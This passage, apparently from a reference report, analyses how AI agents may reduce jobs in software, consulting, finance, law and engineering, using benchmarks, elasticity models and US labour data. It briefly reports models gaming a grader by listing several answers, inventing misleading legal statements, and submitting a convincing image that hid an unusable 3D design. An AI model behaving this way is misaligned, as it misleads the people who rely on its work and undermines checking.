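Managers coordinate people, set goals and take responsibility for the results. A smaller team needs less coordination, even if AI can't do any of it. A lab with 64 researchers and one manager for every eight has eight managers. If agents let 16 researchers do the same work, the lab needs only two. The agents need coordination too, but a model can do much of that, as Claude did when it directed more than 1,000 subagents to build an operating system.

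Setting goals may become a larger part of everyone's work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A Claude model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

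Among Claude sessions that produced code, managers had the highest success rate of the ten largest occupational groups, slightly ahead of software engineers. Perhaps their experience delegating to people helps them direct agents. But Anthropic counted a user's explicit approval as evidence of success, and managers may be more likely to tell Claude that it did what they asked.

If directing AI agents is a kind of management, a researcher who runs 20 of them has started to do a manager's job. Managers would then compete with their own staff for that job. Managers who understand the research well enough to spot a false result would have an advantage over those who mainly allocate work and run meetings.

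A company also needs somebody to answer for its decisions, because it can fire a person who approves a reckless training run but has no comparable way to hold a model accountable. As agents do more, there is more work to answer for, but the company may not need more managers, since one person can be held responsible for a great deal of work. However, that person may not be able to vouch honestly for all of it.

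### Four tests for other professions

Four tests help to predict how soon AI could replace people in other professions:

- **Checking:** can someone check the output cheaply? If checking takes almost as long as doing the work, the employer saves little.
- **Written knowledge:** do documents contain what a worker needs to know? Models learn far more easily from documents than from habits and conversations.
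- **Legal responsibility:** does the law require a named person to do or approve the work?
- **Data:** do the workers control the records that AI could learn from? If they do, the employer needs their consent.

The table applies these tests to five professions, from most to least replaceable. Engineering here means designing physical things. The ratings are rough judgements, and legal rules vary between countries.

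| Profession | Cheap to check? | Knowledge in writing? | Named person required? | Workers control the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Often, by running tests | Mostly | Rarely | Rarely |
| Consulting | Facts yes, advice no | Partly | Rarely | Rarely |
| Finance | Sums yes, forecasts no | Mostly | For audits and some advice | Rarely |
| Law | Seldom, because a lawyer has to read it | Mostly | For most court work and some advice | Rarely |
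| Engineering | Partly, by simulation | Partly | For many buildings and public works | Rarely |

The data test barely separates the five jobs, because employers and clients usually own the files. Workers do control the knowledge that nobody has written down, but how much bargaining power it gives them is a separate question. Consulting and finance are so close that their order could easily be reversed.

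### Software

Software jobs would be replaced first because software does well on all four tests and is where AI has the strongest record. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Import AI (2026) reports that this length was about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

Lawyers and architects can't use this trend to predict when AI will manage their 12-hour tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate was no lower for projects that took people longer, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. AI could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but it couldn't do some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music.

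Software engineers also face competition from people in other professions who use coding agents. In Anthropic's study, software workers succeeded in 34% of the sessions that produced code, and everyone else in 29%. These rates count only sessions with solid evidence of success, such as code that passed its tests. On a looser measure that includes partial success, the rates were 89% and 88%. So an accountant who needs a program to reconcile two ledgers may no longer need an engineer to write it.

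The comparison is limited because people chose their own tasks, and the accountant's program may have been much simpler than the engineer's. Anthropic also inferred occupations from the sessions and couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

Knowing the subject mattered more than having a software job. Sessions by people whom Claude rated as novices at the task met the strict standard 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for people rated intermediate or above. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Coding agents may therefore reduce demand for people whose main skill is writing code and make people who understand the underlying problem more useful.

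### Consulting and finance

Mercor tests AI agents on tasks written by people from firms such as McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and Latham & Watkins. The agent has to find what it needs among a project's emails, spreadsheets and irrelevant files. In the original version, the tasks would have taken a professional 1.8 hours on average, according to Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents*. An agent passed a task in that version only if it met every criterion.

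The best model passed 30% of these tasks in February 2026. By September the best score was 68.6%, according to *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026). Some of the increase came from Mercor making the tasks clearer. In November Mercor listed top scores of 95.3% for consulting, 86.9% for investment banking and 76.7% for corporate law. Mercor normally ranks models by the average share of criteria they meet, so the agent that scored 95.3% probably didn't complete 95.3% of the consulting tasks.

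Reliability is a bigger obstacle to replacing staff than the average score suggests. In September the most consistent leading model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts. An employer can't tell in advance which tasks the model will get wrong, so somebody has to check everything. Bennett and colleagues also found models giving several answers where only one was right, because the old grading system rewarded any response that included the correct one. Such answers would be of little use to a banker's client, and Mercor now gives them no credit.

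Agents score much lower on harder finance tests. The best agent passed 15.8% of Snorkel AI's 101 tasks in building financial models in spreadsheets, and 25.1% of another set that required gathering evidence and complying with rules. These results only weakly support putting finance slightly behind consulting, because no equally hard test exists for consulting.

Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could replace a consultant or banker. Brand and Burnham note that in each test the agent gets one set of instructions and is graded on one set of outputs, while real clients change their minds and leave out details. They expect professionals to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. That could still reduce the number of junior staff, who carry out many of those tasks.

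### Law

Law has an enormous written record, but legal work is expensive to check. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria on 120 legal tasks in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), more than any other model, but it met every criterion on only 27.1% of the tasks.

Both figures can be true because small error rates add up over many criteria. Suppose a model meets each criterion with 96.3% probability and its errors are independent. On a task with four criteria, roughly the average in Mercor's original test, it would meet all of them 86% of the time (0.963^4). With 35 criteria, it would meet all of them only 27% of the time (0.963^35). Its work on the longer list would contain about 1.3 errors on average, but a lawyer would have to check all 35 points to find them. These numbers are only an illustration, since real errors tend to cluster.

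A model can also meet nearly every criterion and still invent things. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses a version of the same test that gives no credit for work containing a false statement serious enough to mislead a reader. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96% of the criteria but averaged 1.68 such statements per task. OpenAI's Astra for Law, a version of its model with built-in legal search, met slightly fewer criteria but averaged 0.03 such statements and came first, fully passing 20.8% of tasks.

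That low rate of invention matters more for legal jobs than a few extra criteria would, because a lawyer who trusts the facts can concentrate on the reasoning. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes such models as already very useful when an experienced lawyer supervises them, and raises the question of when supervision will shrink to a quick look over the finished work. A firm could then meet the legal requirement that a named lawyer sign everything with far fewer staff, so the requirement would help preserve the profession but do less to protect most lawyers' jobs.

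### Engineering

Engineers can test a design by simulation, but some faults appear only after it is built, when they are expensive or dangerous. Much of the knowledge engineers need is also specific to a particular site or factory. In November the best agent passed 27.8% of Snorkel AI's manufacturing tasks, which required combining incomplete evidence from the factory floor, engineers and suppliers. The best pass rate on the broader *Agents' Last Exam* was 45.9%. Sixteen of its 122 tasks were in engineering, including laying out a circuit board, but the overall rate doesn't show how agents did on those.

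AI is improving quickly at design work, though from a very low level. In July 2026, human judges for the Center for AI Safety rated 15.8% of Claude Fable 5's freelance projects at least as good as the professional's version. The best score was 2.5% when the test began less than a year earlier. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was too malformed for a builder to use. Anyone who approved the design from the picture would have missed the problem.

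## How higher output turns into fewer jobs, and how fast

When AI lets each worker produce more, an employer can do the same work with fewer people or more work with the same people. The choice depends largely on whether customers buy more when the price falls. Demand elasticity, written e, is the percentage by which purchases of a service rise when its price falls by one per cent.

Suppose each worker produces U times as much and prices fall in step, to 1/U of their old level. Customers then buy U^e times as much, and each worker supplies U times as much, so the number of workers changes by a factor of:

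U^e / U = U^(e−1)

When U is 2.8, roughly Kwa's first estimate for Anthropic, employment falls by about 40% if e is 0.5, stays the same if e is 1, and rises by about 67% if e is 1.5.

Prices often fall by less than this, since wages are only part of what a service costs. Suppose wages make up 60% of the price of a legal service, and rent, insurance and other costs don't change. The price then falls by 39% instead of 64%. With an e of 1.5, employment falls by 26% instead of rising by 67%. For employment to grow, e would have to exceed about 2.1. If the firm's partners kept the whole saving as profit, customers would buy no more than before, and employment would fall by 64% whatever the value of e.

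Elasticity can also change as the price drops. A small business that couldn't afford to have a lawyer read its lease may pay for that once it costs a third as much. But someone who needs one tax return a year won't buy more of them because the price fell.

### Demand for software and for AI research

Judging by history, demand for software is highly elastic. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that better tools made software cheaper and better, and led to many new products. Customers bought so much more that the number of developers grew, even though each piece of software took less labour.

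Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, expects the same in law, accounting and consulting, according to Fortune (2026). He compares labour to coal, which Britain burned more of after steam engines began to use it more efficiently. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox. The comparison holds only while the work still needs people, as the engines still needed coal.

In *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, the technology writer Stephan Schmidt (2026) accepts that cheaper code means more software but expects fewer developers. He argues that companies are short of good ideas rather than developers, and that one freelancer can now do the work of several. He adds that much of the new software comes from restaurant owners, coaches and teachers, who will never hire a developer.

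His last point is the hardest to reconcile with the historical record, because until recently almost anyone who wanted new software needed a programmer. If U is 2.8 and the elasticity e is 1.5, customers want about 4.7 times as much software. If they write 40% of it themselves, developers supply only 2.8 times as much as before, which takes the same number of developers instead of many more. Anthropic's finding that other professionals succeed with coding agents almost as often as software workers makes this more plausible, though nobody has measured how much software they now write for themselves.

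AI research has no market price because labs mostly do it for themselves. A lab with a fixed research budget behaves as if e were 1, employing the same number of people and getting more research from them. Competition can raise e if a lab expects rivals to use the same tools to get ahead. Scarce compute lowers it, because extra researchers would spend more of their time waiting for chips.

Greenblatt's formula for research pace gives a rough range for how many researchers a lab would want as AI makes them more productive. Suppose that the lab's compute and researchers' pay stay fixed, and that each gain in pace is worth as much to the lab as the last. If AI makes researchers 2.8 times as productive, the lab would want about 3.5 times as many of them. That assumes, as Greenblatt does, that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1. If it is 0.7, the lab would want about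 40% more researchers, and if it is 0.5, about 11% fewer. Anthropic's rapid hiring doesn't show which elasticity is right, because its compute and sales were growing too.

No lab could quickly find 3.5 times as many good researchers, so much of the extra demand would raise pay instead. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models this by dividing workers into three groups. AI can replace the first group, which includes people who do routine coding. Their pay falls with the price of AI, and in the model they move into work that AI doesn't do. The second group builds AI, and its pay grows faster than the economy. The third group, which includes doctors and teachers, neither builds AI nor competes with it, and its pay keeps up with the economy.

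Jackson and Kanik assume that AI cannot replace the people who build it. If AI research were fully automated, those people, who are the best-paid group in the model, would face the same competition from AI as routine coders.

### When AI can do the last task

The demand formula works only while every unit of output takes some human time. If a job consists of tasks that take equal time, and AI does half of them instantly and for free, each worker produces twice as much. If AI does 90% of them, each worker produces ten times as much. The table shows how many workers employers would need for every 100 they had at the start.

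| Share of tasks AI does | Workers if e is 0.5 | Workers if e is 1 | Workers if e is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71 | 100 | 141 |
| 80% | 45 | 100 | 224 |
| 90% | 32 | 100 | 316 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the elasticity of demand (e) is 0.5, most of the jobs disappear well before AI takes over the last task. With an e of 1.5, employment more than triples and then drops to zero. Elastic demand therefore protects a profession only until AI can do all of its work, and employment can fall very sharply right after years of strong hiring.

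Pay can follow a similar path. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which machines take over the simplest tasks first, and doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another. Automating a task pushes wages up by increasing output, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. But it also pushes them down by moving workers into a smaller set of tasks, where they compete with one another. The second effect is smaller than the first early on but larger later.

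In one example, the economy has ten units of machinery for each unit of labour. Wages rise to nearly seven times their starting level as machines take over about 80% of tasks. They then fall by about 85%, returning to their starting level when machines can do 91% of tasks. People still have the other 9% to themselves, but too many workers are competing for those tasks, so pay can collapse before machines can do everything.

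More investment in machinery makes workers scarce again and can raise their wages. Korinek and Suh therefore simulate a race between automation and investment:

- If machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages keep rising.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete.
- If it takes five years, the collapse comes after about three.
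- If a burst of automation leaves a long list of harder tasks for people, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year.

These simulations cover the whole economy, so displaced workers have no other sector to go to. Workers displaced from a single profession may find work elsewhere, although often for less money. Korinek and Suh also find that wages could rise rapidly if AI sped up technological progress enough, even after most work had been automated.

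Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, expect the whole process to be slower. They call the tasks that hold back production "weak links". If machines did everything the software industry does, in unlimited amounts, US output would rise by only about 2%, because everything else would still take as long as before. Unlimited output from half of all paid work would add about 18%. (The first figure assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and the second uses 0.3, their preferred value.)

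They then use their model to project growth under two assumptions. If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then grows without limit before 2060, but only once no essential task needs people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example of such a "weak link": computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Choosing what to study may be a similar weak link in AI research.

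Slow growth in the whole economy does little to protect jobs in one profession. In the software example, the economy's output rises by just 2% even though machines do all of the industry's work. In this kind of model, e for a small industry is about equal to the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is low. With an e of 0.3 and a U of 2.8, employment would fall by about half. That is probably too pessimistic for software. Jones and Tonetti are thinking of tasks like tilling and planting, which can't replace each other, whereas a cheap new program can win customers from many other products. TPRI's account of the industry's past also implies a much higher e.

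### What an hour of AI work costs

Once AI can do a whole job, the cost of that AI limits what an employer will pay a person to do it. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) derives this limit for an economy in which AI can do all work. Hiring a worker saves the computing power that would otherwise do the work, so pay can't stay above the value of that computing power.

Whether pay falls to the limit gradually or suddenly depends on what holds automation back. If chips are scarce, AI takes over a skill's tasks one by one as computing power becomes cheap enough, and pay falls gradually. If chips are plentiful but nobody knows how to automate certain tasks, people who do the last of them can earn far more than the limit. Once someone works out how to automate those tasks, AI takes them over immediately and pay drops all at once.

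Labs are short of compute, so jobs in AI research are more likely to fall gradually. But if the models lack only good judgement about what to study, a single improvement in them could make the fall abrupt.

Restrepo also shows that workers as a whole would earn at least as much as they did before AI, because they could keep working without it. This doesn't protect any particular profession, and he notes that workers' total earnings could fall below their earlier level if AI uses up a limited resource that workers also need. Labour's share of a growing economy would still shrink towards zero.

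In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, 800 agent hours cost $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. At that rate, a working year of 2,000 hours would cost $45,000. If an hour of an agent's work were as good as an hour of a researcher's, an employer would have little reason to pay a researcher more than that.

But if it takes ten agent hours to replace one human hour, roughly the ratio in that experiment, the limit is $225 an hour, or $450,000 a year. The agents got a far better result than the researchers, so ten may be too many. The cost of AI can also fall quickly. If it halved every year, the $450,000 limit would drop to about $56,000 in three years.

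The $18,000 leaves out several costs, including the time people spent setting up the problem and testing the winning method. A company would also have to pay for projects that failed, and an outside customer would pay a price that helped Anthropic recover the cost of developing Claude. Anthropic might have earned more by using the same chips to serve customers or run other experiments. But employing a researcher also costs more than their salary, because the employer pays for payroll taxes, benefits and recruitment.

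Checking the agents' work could easily cost more than running them. Suppose a reviewer who costs $200 an hour spends one hour checking for every five hours of human work that agents replace, which adds $40 to each replaced hour. Even if it took a full agent hour, at $22.50, to replace one human hour, the total would be $62.50, mostly for the reviewer. Cheaper chips would do little to lower that total unless the results also became easier to check.

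### From a hiring freeze to mass layoffs

An employer can shrink without dismissing anyone. If 12% of a firm's staff leave each year and the firm hires nobody, 88% of its original staff remain after one year and 77% after two. It loses a third in a little over three years and half in about five and a half years.

A whole profession would shrink more slowly than a single firm that stops hiring. Many people who leave a firm join another in the same profession, and if no firm is hiring, they are more likely to stay where they are. If only 6% leave the profession each year, it loses about 27% of its workers in five years, just short of the one-third fall that would count as a collapse in employment. Hiring would have collapsed in the first year, so a freeze hurts people trying to enter the profession long before the number employed clearly shows it.

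Layoffs can halve a workforce within a quarter. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion about AI within a year. A company can cut jobs this fast even if AI can't yet do the work, and it may then have to rehire.

### What holds employers back

Employers have to fit AI into their existing systems, and the tasks they automate later are usually harder than the first. An accounting firm may automate data entry in a week but need months to connect an agent to clients' records without exposing one client's records to another.

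Surveys suggest that early adopters seldom cut staff. *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2023 US Census Bureau survey, 83% of firms using AI said it hadn't changed the size of their workforce, 10% said they had expanded and 6% said they had cut jobs. Among firms that had tested AI, 10% said a lack of skilled people had limited their use of it, 9% cited access to data and 8% cited data quality. The survey predates today's agents, which can do much more of a job and need less specialist help to set up.

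Chequer and colleagues also built a model in which AI needs data that workers generate on the job, so a firm that dismisses its staff loses a source of that data. They simulated 20 years in which adoption costs fell by 90%, the amount of work exposed to AI grew ninefold and data went out of date far more slowly. Long-run unemployment stayed below 6.5%, partly because workers retrained. But that rate is weak evidence about any one profession. AI also needs workers' data less in coding, where it can practise against automatic tests, than in a factory or a law firm.

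The time people need to check the AI's work directly limits U. If checking a piece of work takes a person a fifth as long as doing it, that person can produce at most five times as much, however fast the AI is. Some employers may skip the checks, but this is risky where a mistake could lead to a lawsuit.

Some customers will want a person even when AI does the job well. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society chooses to keep human, and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing. But the preference might not last. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, leaving decisions to humans might be hard to defend.

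The sellers of AI could also slow adoption. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a company with a monopoly on AI charges more for it, so employers replace fewer workers. This protection is weak at present because several companies compete to sell advanced models.

### What makes employers hurry

Investors can see a smaller wage bill in the next quarter's accounts, but the damage from losing experienced staff may take years to appear. A chief executive who waits for proof that AI can do the work may look slow compared with a rival who has already announced cuts.

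New firms can shrink a profession even if established firms keep working the same way. Suppose start-ups need only a fifth as many people for the same output and gain 10 percentage points of market share each year. After five years they have half the market, and the profession has 40% fewer jobs. Start-ups have no old systems to replace and no staff to dismiss, so they avoid many of the costs that slow established firms down. They are less of a threat where customers value a long track record or where firms need a licence.

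Competition can also lead firms to automate more than is good for them as a group, because workers are also customers (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026, *The AI Layoff Trap*). A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but every firm in the industry shares the loss of that worker's spending.

For example, suppose a worker costs 100 and AI does the same work for 30, saving 70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining 70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses sales of 35. Suppose the cost of fitting AI into a task rises steadily from zero for the easiest task to 100 for the hardest. If the firms could act together, they would stop when that cost reached 35, the saving minus the lost sales, and would automate 35% of tasks. One firm among very many bears almost none of the lost sales it causes, so it continues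 until the cost reaches 70 and automates 70% of tasks. With only two firms, each would bear half of the loss it causes and automate 52.5%.

Firms in the model automate even when they know all this, because each one does better by automating no matter what the others do. More capable AI makes the problem worse. Each firm hopes to use it to win customers from the rest, but they can't all gain market share at once. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a tax on automation would solve the problem, but that retraining or a basic income would not.

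The mechanism is sound, but the example assumes that workers spend half their income on the products of their own industry. That might be reasonable for an entire economy, but it is far too high for law firms or AI labs, whose former staff buy little of what these employers sell. Lost spending therefore explains little about job cuts in one profession, though it could matter if many industries cut jobs at the same time. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that the effect may be too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly. The pressure to keep up with rivals matters more for AI labs than lost sales.

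A second kind of excessive automation fits skilled professions better. Junior lawyers learn by reviewing contracts, and junior consultants learn by doing the analysis that their seniors present. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) points out that a firm deciding whether to automate this work ignores the skills its juniors would have gained, since they could take those skills to another employer. In the paper's model, an economy where people learn a lot on the job can settle into one of two states. In one, cheaper AI helps managers create new work from which juniors can learn. In the other, which the paper calls a "human-capital trap", firms automate so much entry-level work that few people learn the job.

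Firms' profits are about the same in both states, so firms couldn't tell from their accounts that they were in the trap. Afrouzi and colleagues warn that a general tax on AI could backfire because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create work. They would instead tax the profits from automating tasks and subsidise spending on new tasks. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, also finds that competing firms automate too many early-career tasks. Better automation raises output at first but can later reduce growth, because experienced workers pass on less of what they know.

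The shortage of experienced staff might take ten years to appear. An employer who expects AI to do senior work by then has little reason to train anyone for it. Forecasts of rapid automation can therefore reduce junior hiring now, even if they turn out to be wrong.

### Three paths for one profession

The table shows three ways employment could change in a profession with 100,000 members, assuming that prices fall in step with the rise in output per worker while people are still essential.

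| | Growth | Slow decline | Sudden fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Rises 2.8-fold in five years | Rises 2.8-fold in ten years | Same as growth for three years |
| Demand elasticity | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Tasks that need people | Some remain | Some remain | AI can do the last one after three years |
| Employers' response | Hire more people | Replace only some leavers | Halve their staff in each of the next two years |
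| Jobs after three years | 136,000 | 86,000 | 136,000 |
| Jobs after five years | 167,000 | 77,000 | 34,000 |

On the growth path, pay can rise well above the cost of AI because AI can't do the whole job. This path also depends on customers continuing to buy from professionals instead of using AI themselves.

On the slow path, the profession loses about 5% of its jobs each year and has about 60,000 left after ten years. If 6% of members leave each year, employers don't have to dismiss anyone, but they only need to hire newcomers equal to about 1% of the workforce instead of 6%. People already in the profession could keep their jobs until they retire, even as hiring of graduates collapses.

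For jobs to fall this suddenly, AI must also cost less than workers' pay, even with the cost of any checking included. Otherwise, employers would keep their staff until AI became cheaper or pay fell. Legal duties and loyal customers could slow the cuts or preserve some of the remaining 34,000 jobs.

For the first three years, employment is the same on the growth path and in the sudden fall. The only way to tell them apart in advance is to test whether AI can do the tasks people still do, and at what cost.

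## What hiring, employment and pay show so far

Employment statistics show little sign that jobs have started to disappear across the US economy as a whole, though they can't rule out a sudden fall later. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. Average hourly pay was 3% higher than a year before, the smallest rise in almost six years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026).

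The loss of 6,000 jobs is not statistically significant. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant monthly change at about 122,000. Employers have added an average of 70,000 jobs a month this year, compared with 9,700 in 2025 and 166,000 in 2023 and 2024. The drop since 2024 is less serious than it looks, because retirements and the Trump administration's immigration crackdown have slowed the growth of the workforce. Economists estimate that zero to 40,000 new jobs a month are now enough to keep up with that growth, down from more than 150,000 in 2024.

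The low unemployment rate also makes the labour market look slightly stronger than it is, because people who stop looking for a job no longer count as unemployed, and 178,000 people left the workforce in November. But layoffs are rare. First-time claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the last week of November, the lowest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026), though the Thanksgiving holiday lowered the number somewhat.

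When employers dismiss few people and hire few, people who don't have a job yet suffer most. In October unemployment was 7.5% among people aged 20 to 24 and 3.4% among those aged 25 and over. CBS News' *AI job cuts are rising* (2026) cites an estimate from the bank Goldman Sachs that AI had reduced job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year and added 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate. That is roughly 190,000 jobs in a year, or about 0.1% of the total. An effect of that size could be serious for one group of workers without being noticeable in the national figures.

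### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, the largest payroll company in the US. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up, and compared employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

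| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed groups | About +10% |
| All ages, most exposed group | About +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | About +6% |

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell from 100 to 89 on an index. It would have risen to 110 if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers, so the shortfall was 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. About half of this gap is growth that the exposed occupations missed, so the 19% isn't the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

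This gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. The share of workers leaving their jobs has fallen since 2022 at every age, and among young workers it fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

Base pay has hardly moved. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay after inflation grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, for older workers as well as young ones. Starting pay for young recruits was not clearly related to exposure. However, the records leave out bonuses and shares, which make up the largest part of pay in some of the most exposed jobs, so the study could have missed cuts to total pay there.

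Employment growth also varied with how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on how often people in each occupation hand whole tasks to Claude and how often they work through tasks with it. In occupations where handing over whole tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew by about 10 percentage points less. The difference was smaller for each older group up to the early thirties and close to zero for the oldest. Working through tasks with Claude was not linked to falling employment among young workers, and it was linked to slightly faster growth among workers over 40.

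### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so the end of the technology industry's hiring boom doesn't fully explain it. The gap also barely changes when they account for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates.

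The gap in young workers' job growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to 9 after allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation. In a second sample, which includes firms with shorter records, the same adjustment shrinks the gap from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. Or something else, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic, may have hurt recent graduates, and AI only appears responsible because graduates tend to work in exposed jobs. The payroll data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

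The gap was also changing before ChatGPT's release. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to other occupations between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because office jobs survived the pandemic better than restaurant jobs did. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain by late 2022, but that reversal doesn't explain the other 17.

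The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures every month, reports that an earlier version of the analysis with the fullest set of controls showed a statistically significant decline only from 2024. The lab thinks other causes probably explain the earlier declines. A 2024 start is also more plausible than one in late 2022, because the first version of ChatGPT could do very little of anyone's job unaided.

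The most serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a government survey of households, with a margin of error that includes zero. ADP's sample has too many large firms and leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period, so it would miss young people who joined start-ups. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revised paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. The comparison also stops in 2024, before much of the widening in the gap.

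Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. They ran the surveys in 2023 and 2024, when people used chatbots for advice and drafts and could not yet hand an agent a day's work.

In a survey published in 2026, Ivan Yotzov and co-authors asked almost 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia about the effects of AI. More than 80% said it had not changed employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. Those answers are compatible with the payroll study, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample. An executive who had hired slightly fewer graduates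 than usual might reasonably report no change.

AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in exposed jobs, because the gap kept growing after interest rates peaked and is widest in jobs where people hand whole tasks to AI. But AI could account for well under half of the 19% gap, and the gap may be smaller nationally than in ADP's sample.

### Job cuts that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the November total at 75,321, the highest for that month since 2022. Employers cited AI for 20,992 of these cuts, or 28%, and for 142,393 in the year to date, according to the German market report *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). In all of 2025, they cited AI for 54,836.

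Total announced job cuts, by contrast, fell 41%, from about 1.17 million in the first 11 months of 2025 to 692,510 in the same months of 2026. More than half of the fall came from government, which announced very large cuts in 2025 and 92% fewer in 2026. Outside government, cuts fell by a little under a quarter.

The number of job cuts attributed to AI is small for an economy with 159 million jobs. Over 11 months, employers blamed AI for fewer cuts than there were first-time claims for unemployment benefits in a single week when claims were very low. The number also varies enormously from month to month. International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026) reports that employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May but only 1,265 in October. This drop does not reflect a decline in AI's ability to do office work. A few big announcements can dominate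 a month's total, and the reasons companies give for cuts change with the mood of investors and the press.

When companies cut jobs, they have good reason to mention AI rather than admit to weak sales or overhiring. Greg Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told CBS News that investors usually dislike layoffs but respond better when a company presents them as part of an AI strategy. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes the cuts at Block as "AI washing", or using AI as a flattering excuse.

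An employer that honestly attributes job cuts to AI may mean that AI now does the work, or that the employer needs the money for chips and software. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that AI was replacing the budget for these roles whether or not it was replacing the people. The firm's count includes both kinds of cuts, but only those where AI does the work are displacement as this reference defines it.

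The count also includes plans, some of which span several years. The household-goods maker Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030. If 12% of those workers leave each year anyway, the company could reach its target without dismissing anybody. Marketplace reports that Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate alluded to AI but did not always explicitly tie the cuts to it.

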